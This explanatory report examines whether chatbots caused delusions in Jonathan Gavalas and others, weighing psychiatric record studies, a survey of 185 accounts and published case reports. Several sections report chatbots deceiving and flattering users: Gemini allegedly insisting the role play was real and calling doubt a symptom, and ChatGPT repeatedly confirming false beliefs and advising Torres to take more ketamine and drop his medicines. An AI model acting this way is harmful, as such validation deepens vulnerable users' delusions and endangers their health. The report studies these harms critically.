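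His beliefs also followed Gemini's messages closely. The robot body, the federal investigation and the idea of leaving his own body all appear in text the chatbot generated. This is weaker evidence that Gemini caused his delusions than it may seem, because delusions often draw on a person's surroundings. A patient in the 1950s might have believed the radio was talking about him, without the radio having made him ill. Many other people had access to the same model, voice and memory features that summer, and few are known to have had a similar experience, so something about Gavalas or his situation presumably mattered too.

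Another possibility is that he was already becoming ill and Gemini supplied the storyline of his delusions. The early lapses fit this, as does the large number of messages, since people who are becoming manic or psychotic may talk or write for hours. On this view, his heavy use was partly a symptom. He also seems to have become suspicious of a black SUV without prompting from Gemini. Chow reports that he sent Gemini a photo of its number plate and Gemini replied, "Your instincts were correct."

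But by the time of that photo, Gemini had allegedly been telling him that agents were after him, and its reply linked the car to the Miami trip. His suspicion therefore doesn't show that he was ill before August. Only the missed court dates, the licence and the mortgage can be dated to before then, and all of them have everyday explanations. The early chats about his marriage and AI sentience, as Jargon describes them, would not be unusual for a healthy person. In the main accounts, no friend or colleague recalls him having strange beliefs before he used Gemini.

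The chats may also have begun as a game that Gavalas, who liked video games, came to believe. Google similarly describes them as role play, but has not said that he came to believe the story. According to NDTV, the conversations moved from everyday subjects to science fiction and AI consciousness, and then to a scenario in which Gemini cast him as a "spy" helping it navigate the human world. When the chatbot broke character, he often steered it back into the story.

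The best evidence for this reading is that he asked Gemini, in August by Chow's dating, whether it was all role play. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Gizmodo, Gemini answered no and urged him to get past the "psychological buffer" that stopped him from treating the messages as real. It also allegedly called his question a "dissociation response", dissociation being a feeling of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings. That reply, which treated his healthy doubt as a symptom, is the closest thing to a psychiatric opinion of Gavalas in the public record.

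Gavalas does not seem to have been role-playing by the end. Daily Citizen reports that when Gemini wrote that it could not feel love as a human does, he panicked and replied "Yes you can", adding "Of course you love me." Someone who was role-playing might be annoyed when Gemini broke character, but would have little reason to panic. Less than two weeks before his death, Gavalas told Gemini that it was not an AI but "just a person", and Gemini agreed.

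The role-play explanation has the most direct support in the published messages, but it explains only how the belief grew. He could have started with a game whether he was healthy or already falling ill. The evidence leans slightly against a full psychosis before August, because he was doing a demanding job alongside his father and could still ask whether it was all a game, but it does not rule out the early stages of an illness.

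### Records that could settle it

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The family could release part of it now, and Google could ask for much of the rest if the lawsuit goes ahead. The most useful records would be:

- Medical, insurance and pharmacy records from before August 2025. A prescription for an antipsychotic or a mood stabiliser would seriously weaken the claim that he had no history of mental illness. A recent check-up with nothing unusual in it would support the claim a little.
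- The psychiatric history of his close relatives, which would help to show whether he had an inherited risk.
- The medical examiner's file, including any toxicology results. A clean result would make recent drug use less likely, but tests can miss substances taken weeks earlier.
- His Gemini chats from before 25 August, together with his emails and texts from the first half of 2025. If he was already writing about surveillance or a secret mission in the spring, the illness probably came first. If those messages are ordinary, the case against Gemini becomes stronger.
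- The times of his messages, along with data from his phone. Long gaps every night would suggest that he was sleeping. If he was writing at all hours for days before his beliefs took hold, lost sleep or mania would become a more likely part of the explanation.
- Testimony from his wife, his colleagues and anyone who dealt with him in the court case. His wife lived with him until at least January 2025 and may know things about his moods, sleep and drinking that his father never saw. None of the main published accounts quotes her, apart from what she told police.

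## What did the Danish study of psychiatric records find, and does it apply to him?

Søren Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study of nearly 54,000 patients, tried ChatGPT after its release in late 2022. He had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, he said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The idea led to the study, and he first published it as an editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin in August 2023.

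### The 2023 hypothesis

According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), Østergaard argued in the editorial that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine. He thought that this conflict, which he called "cognitive dissonance", might set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot also confirmed the person's far-fetched ideas. His hypothetical examples included a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and another who is convinced that he and ChatGPT have worked out how to save the planet's climate. Nobody had verified a real case at that point, so the editorial was a prediction.

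Østergaard's hypothesis was about people "prone to psychosis", a wider group than people with a diagnosis. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) urged special care for people who know they are vulnerable because they have a mental illness or a family history of severe mental illness. The hypothesis therefore covers Gavalas only if he had a hidden vulnerability, and nobody can infer one just from his delusions. Otherwise, every deluded user would count as prone to psychosis, and no case could show that chatbots endanger anyone else.

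By August 2025, users, relatives and journalists had written to Østergaard about episodes like the ones he had imagined. Dolan reports that monthly views of his editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June of that year. Because people chose whether to write to him, the letters could not show how common such episodes were. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" chatbots played a causal part, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it. He wanted clinicians to publish case reports and researchers to interview patients and run experiments with volunteers. Searching existing medical records was quicker than any of these, and it could at least show whether the problem was reaching psychiatric wards and clinics.

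### How the team searched the records

Østergaard searched the records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, and they published the results in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in February 2026. The services provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care in an area of about 1.4 million people. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Staff had written more than ten million notes about these patients.

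The team searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "ChatGBT" and "chatboot". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, or fewer than one note in every 55,000.

Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen then independently read the notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to the patient's symptoms. They resolved disagreements through discussion and concluded that 38 of the 126 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences.

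These judgements rest on what clinicians chose to write down, and a note about a patient's chatbot use contains much less information than the conversation itself. In the Gavalas case, the chat log survives, but there is no known note from a clinician who examined him.

### What happened to the 38 patients

Delusions were the most common problem, but they account for fewer than a third of the 38 cases. Petrova gives these figures:

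- In 11 patients, delusions appeared to get worse. Østergaard mentions grandiose delusions and paranoia as examples of what chatbots seem to strengthen.
- Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Either the chatbot seemed to make suicidal thoughts worse, or the patient had asked it about ways to injure themselves.
- Five patients with eating disorders used a chatbot to fixate on counting calories.
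- If the team counted nobody twice, that leaves 16 patients with other problems. A few had worsened mania. Others had obsessive-compulsive disorder and used a chatbot compulsively to try to relieve intrusive thoughts.

The eating-disorder cases show how different these harms can be from what happened to Gavalas. A chatbot may count a patient's calories correctly and still leave her worse off, because the answers help her do something her doctors are trying to help her stop. Similarly, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask twenty times whether a door handle could have infected him, and the relief after each answer gives him a reason to ask again. Neither patient needs to believe anything false about the chatbot. The study's figure for chatbot-linked delusions is 11, so news reports that present all 38 patients as cases of "AI psychosis" overstate the number.

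Mania may also get worse without the chatbot confirming a false belief. In his 2025 editorial, Østergaard suggested that a chatbot might heighten an elated mood, keep up with racing thoughts, encourage sexual impulses and reduce the user's sleep. To test this, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be mildly manic. ChatGPT matched his enthusiasm, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress he had supposedly met at a family dinner, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. He acknowledged that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot's replies. The few cases of worsened mania in the records are consistent with his idea, but they can't show which of the four mechanisms, if any, was involved.

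The team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company when they were lonely, and another 20 who had used them to organise practical tasks. The notes therefore described at least as many patients with constructive uses as patients with possible harm. This doesn't show that chatbots do psychiatric patients more good than harm, since help with practical tasks hardly makes up for a worsened delusion. Østergaard remains sceptical about chatbots as therapists. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he said that researchers should test them in controlled trials as rigorously as any other treatment, and that the trials so far had not impressed him.

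### Why 7 in 10,000 is not the risk

Of the 54,000 patients, 38, or about 7 in 10,000, had notes that mentioned a chatbot in a way that suggested harm. For worsened delusions alone, the figure was 11, or about 2 in 10,000. The true risk of a chatbot harming a psychiatric patient could be much higher or lower, because these figures depend on what happened to be written in the notes.

Clinicians in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who had mentioned them or whose use staff had learned of in some other way. It would also have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "Claude". If, for example, staff recorded one harmful case in ten, there would have been 380 such patients, or 70 in 10,000. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many others went unrecorded, but the study provides no way to estimate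 how many.

Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used chatbots. If one in ten did, the 38 cases came from 5,400 users, a rate of 70 in 10,000. If half did, they came from 27,000 users, and the rate falls to 14 in 10,000. Dividing the 38 cases by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, but that isn't a reliable rate for users, because a psychiatrist is far more likely to write about a chatbot that a patient thinks is sending him secret messages than about one that helped him with a recipe.

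The study also had no comparison group. Delusions come and go in people who have never used a chatbot, so some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to follow similar patients who did and did not use one, and compare how many in each group got worse. Even that could mislead, because patients who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. The Danish team acknowledged that their study does not show cause and effect.

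Notes mentioning possible harm became more frequent over the study period. More patients were presumably using chatbots by 2025, and Østergaard thinks part of the rise came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The trend therefore can't show whether chatbots became more dangerous for each user.

A later American study suggests how much these rates depend on what researchers count. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients and classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). That is about 1.3 in 10,000, far below the Danish rate of 7 in 10,000. But the Vanderbilt team counted only psychosis, so the fairer comparison is with the 11 Danish patients whose delusions got worse, and those two rates are close.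 The agreement may be a coincidence, as both figures depend on what clinicians wrote down.

The Vanderbilt team found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no evidence of having used it. So a note that a patient believes ChatGPT controls the hospital does not establish that he has used it. The people who read the Danish records also had to rely on the notes to distinguish patients who had used AI from those who only had delusions about it.

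### Does the study apply to Gavalas?

The study applies to Gavalas only indirectly, because everyone in it was a psychiatric patient and its evidence is about existing illness getting worse. To find out whether chatbots can make healthy people ill, researchers would have to follow people who are well at the start.

A man in Aarhus with the same experience as Gavalas would almost certainly not have been among the 38 patients. As far as the public record shows, Gavalas never saw a psychiatrist, so there would have been no notes to search. He used Gemini, which was not one of the search terms, and the records stop in June 2025, about six weeks before he switched on Gemini Live. The study is also not evidence that people without psychiatric records are safe, because its search would miss any cases among them, even if there were thousands.

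The region's services include emergency care, however, so some of the 54,000 patients may have first seen a psychiatrist because of an illness that began during heavy chatbot use. Those patients would resemble Gavalas much more closely, but the Danish team did not set out to study them separately. Psychiatric News reports that 61% of the Vanderbilt team's chatbot cases were in a first episode, although the chatbot had mostly worsened existing symptoms.

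The relevance of the Danish findings to Gavalas depends on whether he was already becoming ill by August 2025, which the study can't help determine. Østergaard is also concerned about users who are still "in the process of developing" a delusion. If Gavalas was in the early stages of an illness, Gemini's reply to his photo of a number plate, "Your instincts were correct", is the kind of confirmation that worries Østergaard, and the 11 Danish patients are a reasonable comparison. If he was well, the study has almost no bearing on how he became ill.

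John Jacquez, a 34-year-old Californian who is suing OpenAI, resembles the Danish patients much more closely than Gavalas does. He had a diagnosis of schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of schizophrenia with episodes of mania or depression, and had managed it for years. Dupré reports in *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds* that Jacquez says ChatGPT then sent him into a devastating psychosis. His account and the one in the Gavalas complaint are both allegations. Even if both are true, the Danish study gives far more support to the claim that a chatbot worsened Jacquez's illness than to the claim that one made Gavalas ill.

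### How the news put them together

The Danish study and the Gavalas lawsuit became public within weeks of each other. Three days after Joel Gavalas filed his complaint, Gioino (2026) covered the study in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* and mentioned that a chatbot had "this week" allegedly told a man to commit "mass casualty" at a major airport. Gioino did not name Jonathan Gavalas, but the allegation is clearly the one in his father's complaint, which Bloomberg Government had reported the day it was filed.

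The Danish study did not attempt to measure "how dangerous AI psychosis really is", as the article's headline claimed, and the headline could easily lead readers to conclude that the researchers had explained what happened in Florida. Gioino also wrote that a "very high percentage" of the cases involved delusions and mania, but worsened delusions made up 11 of the 38 cases, or 29%, and only a few patients had worsened mania. The article contrasts the harms with "only" 32 patients who were helped, out of nearly 54,000, but the number who may have been harmed was similarly small, at 38 from the same group.

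Dupré noted in February that delusional spirals have affected people with no history of serious mental illness. Her statement was based on press reporting, including her own outlet's, and the Danish records neither support nor contradict it.

### Advice to clinicians

Østergaard wants mental-health staff to ask patients whether they use chatbots, what they use them for and what effect it has. He told Gioino that staff need to be familiar with chatbots themselves, or they will struggle to ask relevant questions. He thinks the evidence already justifies warning people with a severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, that chatbot use is risky. In his 2025 editorial he proposed including this warning in psychoeducation, the teaching about an illness that psychiatric services give to patients and their relatives.

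Asking patients about chatbot use seems sensible even though the study is weak evidence about cause. It takes a minute or two and is unlikely to do harm. The Danish figures are hard to interpret because we don't know how many patients used chatbots. If every clinician asked every patient, researchers could at least count the users.

The advice would probably not have reached Gavalas, because it depends on a person having a clinician or knowing that he is vulnerable. Østergaard's proposals for companies and governments would cover more people, since they don't require anyone to know in advance which users are at risk. Petrova reports that he and his colleagues suggest developers build chatbots to detect signs of psychosis and steer the conversation towards professional help. He also wants governments to require "psychological safety tests" before a chatbot goes on sale. Both measures would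 have to work in conversations that run for weeks, as Gavalas's with Gemini did.

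## How many affected people had no psychiatric history?

Nobody has reliably measured the share of affected people who had no psychiatric history. In the largest collection of first-hand reports, 45% of people mentioned no psychiatric diagnosis. Researchers who reviewed hospital records from Tennessee judged that only about one in ten patients with chatbot-linked psychosis had been healthy beforehand. Both sources contain far more people with no earlier psychosis than people with no psychiatric history of any kind, and news reports often fail to distinguish the two groups.

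### The survey of 185 reports

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts of mental-health harm that people linked to a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group for affected people and their families, collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. It removed identifying details before sending the accounts to King's College London. The researchers discarded 52 responses that were empty, duplicates or too short to use. That left 95 accounts by people writing about themselves and 90 by people writing about someone else, usually a close relative or partner.

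Two clinicians read each report and rated whether it showed particular features, such as lost sleep or a grandiose belief. They could mark a feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and Hamilton Morrin settled their disagreements. The published percentages count only features marked "present". Delusions were present in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%).

Delusions are hard to judge from short written accounts. A wife might write that her husband thinks ChatGPT is alive without saying whether he would listen to a counter-argument. Before Morrin stepped in, the raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports, but they would have agreed in about 39% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (70.8 − 39) ÷ (100 − 39), or 0.52, which is moderate.

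The raters also judged that 83 of the reports (44.9%) described the first appearance of a mental illness. That percentage shouldn't be given much weight, because kappa was only 0.35. The raters' agreement was 74.1%, higher than for delusions, but about 60% would be expected by chance because most reports fell into the same few categories.

### What the 32.4% figure misses

Sixty of the reports (32.4%) mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 11 (5.9%) mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder. Some people in the other two-thirds may have had a psychiatric history that went unreported, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, according to a note under the study's main table. For example, a mother describing her son's belief that a chatbot was alive might not have thought to mention that he took antidepressants at 19.

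Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 (54.7%) reported a psychiatric diagnosis. Of the 90 who wrote about someone else, only 8 (8.9%) mentioned that the person had one. If the people they described had diagnoses at the same rate as the first group, the count would be about 49 instead of 8, and the overall figure would be 55% instead of 32.4%.

The first-hand reports are therefore the better guide. In them, 43 of 95 people (45%) had no reported diagnosis, though some may have had an unrecognised or undisclosed illness. Only 8 of the 95 reported an earlier psychotic disorder.

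The 45% figure is hard to apply to someone like Jonathan Gavalas because it covers every kind of harm people reported. Only 46 of the 95 first-hand accounts clearly described delusions, while others described problems such as compulsive use. "Psychiatric diagnosis" is also a very broad category. Surveys suggest that close to half of Americans meet the criteria for some mental disorder during their lives, so a past diagnosis of anxiety does not make a person very unusual.

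### Who fills in such a form?

This sample probably contains too large a share of people without a psychiatric history, because everyone in it had decided that a chatbot caused harm and had then found a support group's website. People who had never been ill have more reason to blame the chatbot and to look for others with the same story. Someone whose schizophrenia came back during a month of heavy chatbot use might well blame the schizophrenia instead.

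Press coverage may have added to the effect, since stories about previously healthy people are likely to bring in others like them. The New York Times published a long article about Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no known history of mental illness, the day after the survey opened. According to Michigan Public (2026), a man called James read the article while he still believed he had to rescue his chatbot, and recognised what had happened to him. KION reports that he is now in regular touch with Brooks, who helps to lead The Human Line Project.

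The first-hand form could also hardly reach people who still believe that their chatbot is conscious and loves them, since they do not usually think it has harmed them. The raters recorded a loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer see that the belief might be mistaken, in 60.0% of the accounts by relatives and friends but only 22.1% of the first-hand ones. If a history of psychosis makes it harder to regain insight, the first-hand accounts would include too few people with that history. The survey does not show how far this offsets the other pressures.

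The Human Line Project's chief executive co-wrote the study, although the King's College team did the coding independently. Morrin and his colleague Thomas Pollak declare funding from OpenAI for unrelated mental-health research. The study presents its results as an early warning signal and makes no claim about how common these harms are.

### What the reports had in common

After delusions, loss of insight was the most common feature of the episodes, appearing in 40.5% of all reports. Lost sleep appeared in 15.7% and compulsive chatbot use in 13.0%. Raters classed use as compulsive if the person could not control it and either put it ahead of other activities or continued despite recognising the harm. Another 'intensive use' category applied to the 22.7% who chatted for most of their waking hours, or repeatedly chatted overnight or for eight hours or more.

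The figure for sleep is probably much too low. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about sleep, so it came up only when somebody chose to mention it. The form did ask whether the person had withdrawn from other people, and the raters found isolation in 84.4% of accounts from relatives and friends, compared with 30.5% of first-hand accounts.

Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102 reports with clear delusions, followed by religious themes with 18. Here too, the form may have raised the count for AI consciousness, because it included a direct question to relatives and friends about whether the person had described the AI as "conscious, alive, or a real person". A yes could mean a fixed delusion or an opinion that a sizeable minority of American adults share. But the theme was also the most common in the first-hand accounts, with 16 of 95,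 so the form cannot explain all of its lead. Gavalas's belief that his AI wife was conscious fits this theme, though only 15 of the 185 reports described a romantic attachment to the AI.

Gavalas was also close to the survey's median age of 35. Of the 80 people whose gender was recorded, 55 were men. ChatGPT featured in 126 reports and Gemini in 8, which may just reflect how many people use each.

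Relationships broke down in a third of the reports, 31 people lost jobs and 39 went into hospital. Four of the accounts by relatives and friends described a death by suicide. The raters found a clear recovery in only 8 reports, but relatives and friends had little reason to mention one, and many people probably wrote while the episode was still recent.

### "You're not crazy"

A careful psychiatric interview can reveal more than a short survey answer. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms A", a 26-year-old American medical professional. Doctors examined her during two hospital stays and read her chat logs.

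She had never been psychotic or manic, but her medical chart listed major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She was taking the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. UCSF, where she was treated, wrote in an article that she had "no history of psychosis" but several risk factors (UCSF, 2026). A reader skimming that sentence could easily conclude that she had no psychiatric history.

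Her episode began after she had gone 36 hours without proper sleep while on call. She started using ChatGPT, partly for everyday questions, and then asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

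ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed online traces of him and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it reassured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking rapidly and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared completely on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night when she needed it, and she went home after seven days. So many things changed at once that nobody can say which of them cleared the delusions. The diagnosis also remained open, with "unspecified psychosis" on her chart and bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

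Her psychiatrist then took her off cariprazine and put her back on both earlier medicines. She returned to ChatGPT and named it Alfred. Three months after her first hospital stay, she lost sleep again, this time during air travel, and then came to believe once more that she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back to hospital for three days and recovered on cariprazine.

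By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues report that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests that she could become psychotic with little help from a chatbot. However, they concluded from the logs of the first episode that the chatbot had helped that delusion form. They think the most likely diagnoses are brief psychotic disorder and a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep.

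Ms A knew a good deal about how language models work from using them in her studies and her job, but this did not protect her from delusions. She also told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking", which medical charts don't normally record.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, used ChatGPT for routine office work until he began discussing simulation theory, the idea that reality is an artificial illusion. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that the chatbot called him "one of the Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. For about a week, Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it.

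eWeek writes that he had no prior history of mental illness. The original New York Times text, which the AI Incident Database carries, is more careful. It says that he had no history of mental illness "that might cause breaks with reality", and attributes this to Torres and his mother. The longer wording leaves room for anxiety or depression. Torres was in fact taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medicine, so he had probably seen a doctor about one or both problems.

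He was also taking ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make the world feel unreal even in healthy people. ChatGPT advised him to take more of it and to give up the other two medicines. The ketamine, the change in his other medicines and the conversation may all have contributed to his doubts about whether the universe was real.

More is known about Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, because he gave The New York Times his entire chat history. The newspaper's account, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, begins in May 2025 with an innocent question about the number pi. Over the next 21 days, Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He contacted the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber-security centre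 to warn them.

The article and Fortune (2025) both state as fact that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Michigan Public attributes the statement to Brooks, who is probably the source for all three. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but no report mentions anyone checking his medical records.

Brooks had been through a contentious divorce, during which he had to dissolve his business. During the conversation, he skipped meals, slept little and smoked more cannabis than usual. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The episode may also have partly caused his heavier cannabis use, since he smoked more as the conversation made him more anxious.

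Brooks's therapist disagreed with Vasan and told the newspaper that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither had seen Brooks in May. Vasan worked from transcripts, and the therapist first met him in July, after Brooks had given up the belief.

The way the episode ended partly supports the therapist. Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. When he finally described the discovery to Gemini, Gemini put the chance of the story being true at close to 0%. He then argued with ChatGPT until it said the work was not real, and he dropped the idea. A person with a fixed delusion would more often find a reason to dismiss Gemini's answer. His best friend, Louis, had also been excited by the supposed discovery, and nobody suggests that Louis was ill. So Brooks may have held an overvalued idea rather than a delusion,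 at least by the end, though his sleeplessness and frantic activity would still worry a psychiatrist.

| Person | Psychiatric history | Other stressors | Main belief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A, 26 | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no psychosis or mania | Lost sleep, a stimulant, an antidepressant, her brother's death | She could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT | Two hospital stays; delusions cleared each time |
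| Eugene Torres, 42 | None that might cause psychosis, according to him and his mother | Ketamine, changes to his medicines | He was trapped in a false universe | About a week of delusional belief |
| Allan Brooks, 47 | None, according to him | Past divorce and loss of his business, lost sleep, missed meals, cannabis | He had discovered world-changing mathematics | Gave up the belief after three weeks; later had therapy |

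### The 17 cases from the press

Before any large survey existed, Morrin and a wider group of colleagues looked for patterns in cases that journalists had reported. Scientific American covered an early version of their review with 17 cases. The version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* has 20, according to Augustin and colleagues. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a short abstract of the same work, reports about 15. These sets of cases overlap, so adding them together would count some cases more than once.

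The review found three recurring themes: a spiritual or messianic revelation, a belief that the AI is sentient or godlike, and a romantic or other strong attachment to it. The fixation often grew out of practical use of the chatbot, as it did for Torres and Brooks.

The review is much less useful for estimating how many people had been well. Au Yeung and colleagues say that nobody has clinically validated these cases, and that many people in the wider reports of "AI psychosis" had earlier mental-health conditions. Augustin and colleagues warn that the psychiatric histories often come from the person concerned or from the press. Reporters also have a reason to prefer cases involving previously healthy people, because they make more surprising stories than the return of a known illness. For example, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues summarise the case of "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother with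 no previous psychiatric history who asked ChatGPT for advice about her marriage and came to believe in interdimensional guardians.

According to the abstract, current evidence shows reinforcement of delusions by chatbots "rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia". This leaves open whether a healthy person could develop a shorter or milder delusional episode, which is what most of the press reports describe.

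### What share had no history?

Hospital records offer a check on self-reported psychiatric history. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes the 28 Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis. Although 17 were in their first psychotic episode, 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

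Only four patients had no outpatient history, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had one. Most of the first-episode patients had therefore received psychiatric care before their psychosis, unless the records also counted treatment that began with the episode. The researchers classified only 3 of the 28 patients (10.7%) as having been healthy before the chatbot set off new symptoms.

The raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83.3% of cases, and with so few patients, moving two more into the "previously healthy" category would have raised the share from 11% to 18%. The study also included only people who had received mental-health care and had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That excludes someone like Gavalas, who as far as anyone knows never saw a psychiatrist, and probably Brooks.

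So the hospital figure is likely too low for affected people in general, and the survey's 45% may well be too high. A reasonable but weak estimate is that between a tenth and a half of known cases lack a psychiatric history, and a better study could produce a figure outside that range. The evidence that most people had no earlier psychosis is stronger, because the survey and the hospital records both support it despite the very different ways their cases were found.

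All these figures describe known cases, which are probably a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about half a million people a week, although many of them would have been ill anyway.

Even an accurate share would not show how risky chatbots are for people without a psychiatric history. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 users have no such history and 200 do, and that a history makes a chatbot-linked delusion five times as likely. There would then be 1,000 cases among people with a history for every 800 among people without one, so people without a history would make up 44% of all cases. That is almost the same as the share in the first-hand reports. Many of the people affected could therefore have no psychiatric history even if having one is a strong risk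 factor.

### Which other risk factors recur?

Lost sleep is the most consistent factor. It came before both of Ms A's episodes. Brooks was staying up late and waking early to talk to ChatGPT, so his chatbot use and lost sleep could have made each other worse.

Drugs and medicines appear almost as often. Besides Ms A's stimulant, Torres's ketamine and Brooks's cannabis, two other case reports involve drug-induced psychosis. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who used AI often at work and had earlier become psychotic after taking anabolic steroids and cannabis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Either man might have become ill without a chatbot.

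Many of the people had also been through a loss or a family crisis. Ms A was grieving, Brooks had been through a divorce and Allyson was unhappy in her marriage. Gavalas fits this pattern, since he was getting divorced and facing a criminal charge. How he was sleeping and whether he took any drugs are unknown.

Bereavement, cannabis use and bad sleep are also common among people who use chatbots without trouble, so none of this proves that these factors raise the risk. Researchers would need to compare affected users with similar users who stayed well. The Vanderbilt team made a small comparison of this kind, using 17 patients with recorded psychosis whose chatbot use had been harmless, such as looking up recipes. A first psychotic episode was more common among the affected patients (60.7% against 17.6%), while earlier hospital stays, medication and suicide attempts did not clearly distinguish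 the two groups. The result suggests that the early phase of a psychotic illness may be a particularly dangerous time to use a chatbot heavily, although clinicians may also ask more about recent events when a patient first becomes psychotic.

Pierre and colleagues suspect that many people whom the press describes as previously healthy had risk factors that nobody looked for. Their list includes mild or undiagnosed mood disorders, a family history of psychosis, heavy caffeine use, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to join in a fantasy. A doctor could ask about all of these in an interview, but most would never appear in a medical record or a newspaper article. The list is so long that nearly everyone would have something on it, so it is more useful for understanding a patient's illness than for predicting who will become ill.

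## How could a chatbot lead a healthy person into a false belief?

Several researchers have proposed explanations that do not require the user to be ill. These explanations start from people's ordinary habit of becoming more confident in an idea when someone agrees with them. Whether the added confidence is sensible depends on who is agreeing.

### Ten agreeing messages

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his chatbot is conscious, or odds of 1 to 99. He mentions the idea, the chatbot agrees, and he treats each agreeing message as evidence that doubles the odds. After one message the odds are 2 to 99. After five they are 32 to 99, or about 24%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

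Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows where he goes wrong:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the message if the idea is true ÷ chance of the message if it is false)

A friend who agrees with 80% of a user's true ideas and 40% of his false ones is twice as likely to agree when an idea is true, so her agreement should double his odds that it is true. If a chatbot agrees with every idea, true or false, its agreement should not change those odds. A user who starts out 1% confident in an idea and fully discounts the chatbot's agreement is still 1% confident after ten messages.

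The man's arithmetic is correct, but he gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the friend's and counts the same opinion ten times. Even the friend's agreement would justify only one doubling if she kept repeating herself.

### A simulated user and a flattering bot

In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a similar mistake into a simulation. Their user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50% for each. In the simulated world, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

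1. The user gives an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, which stand for the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just given, true or not.
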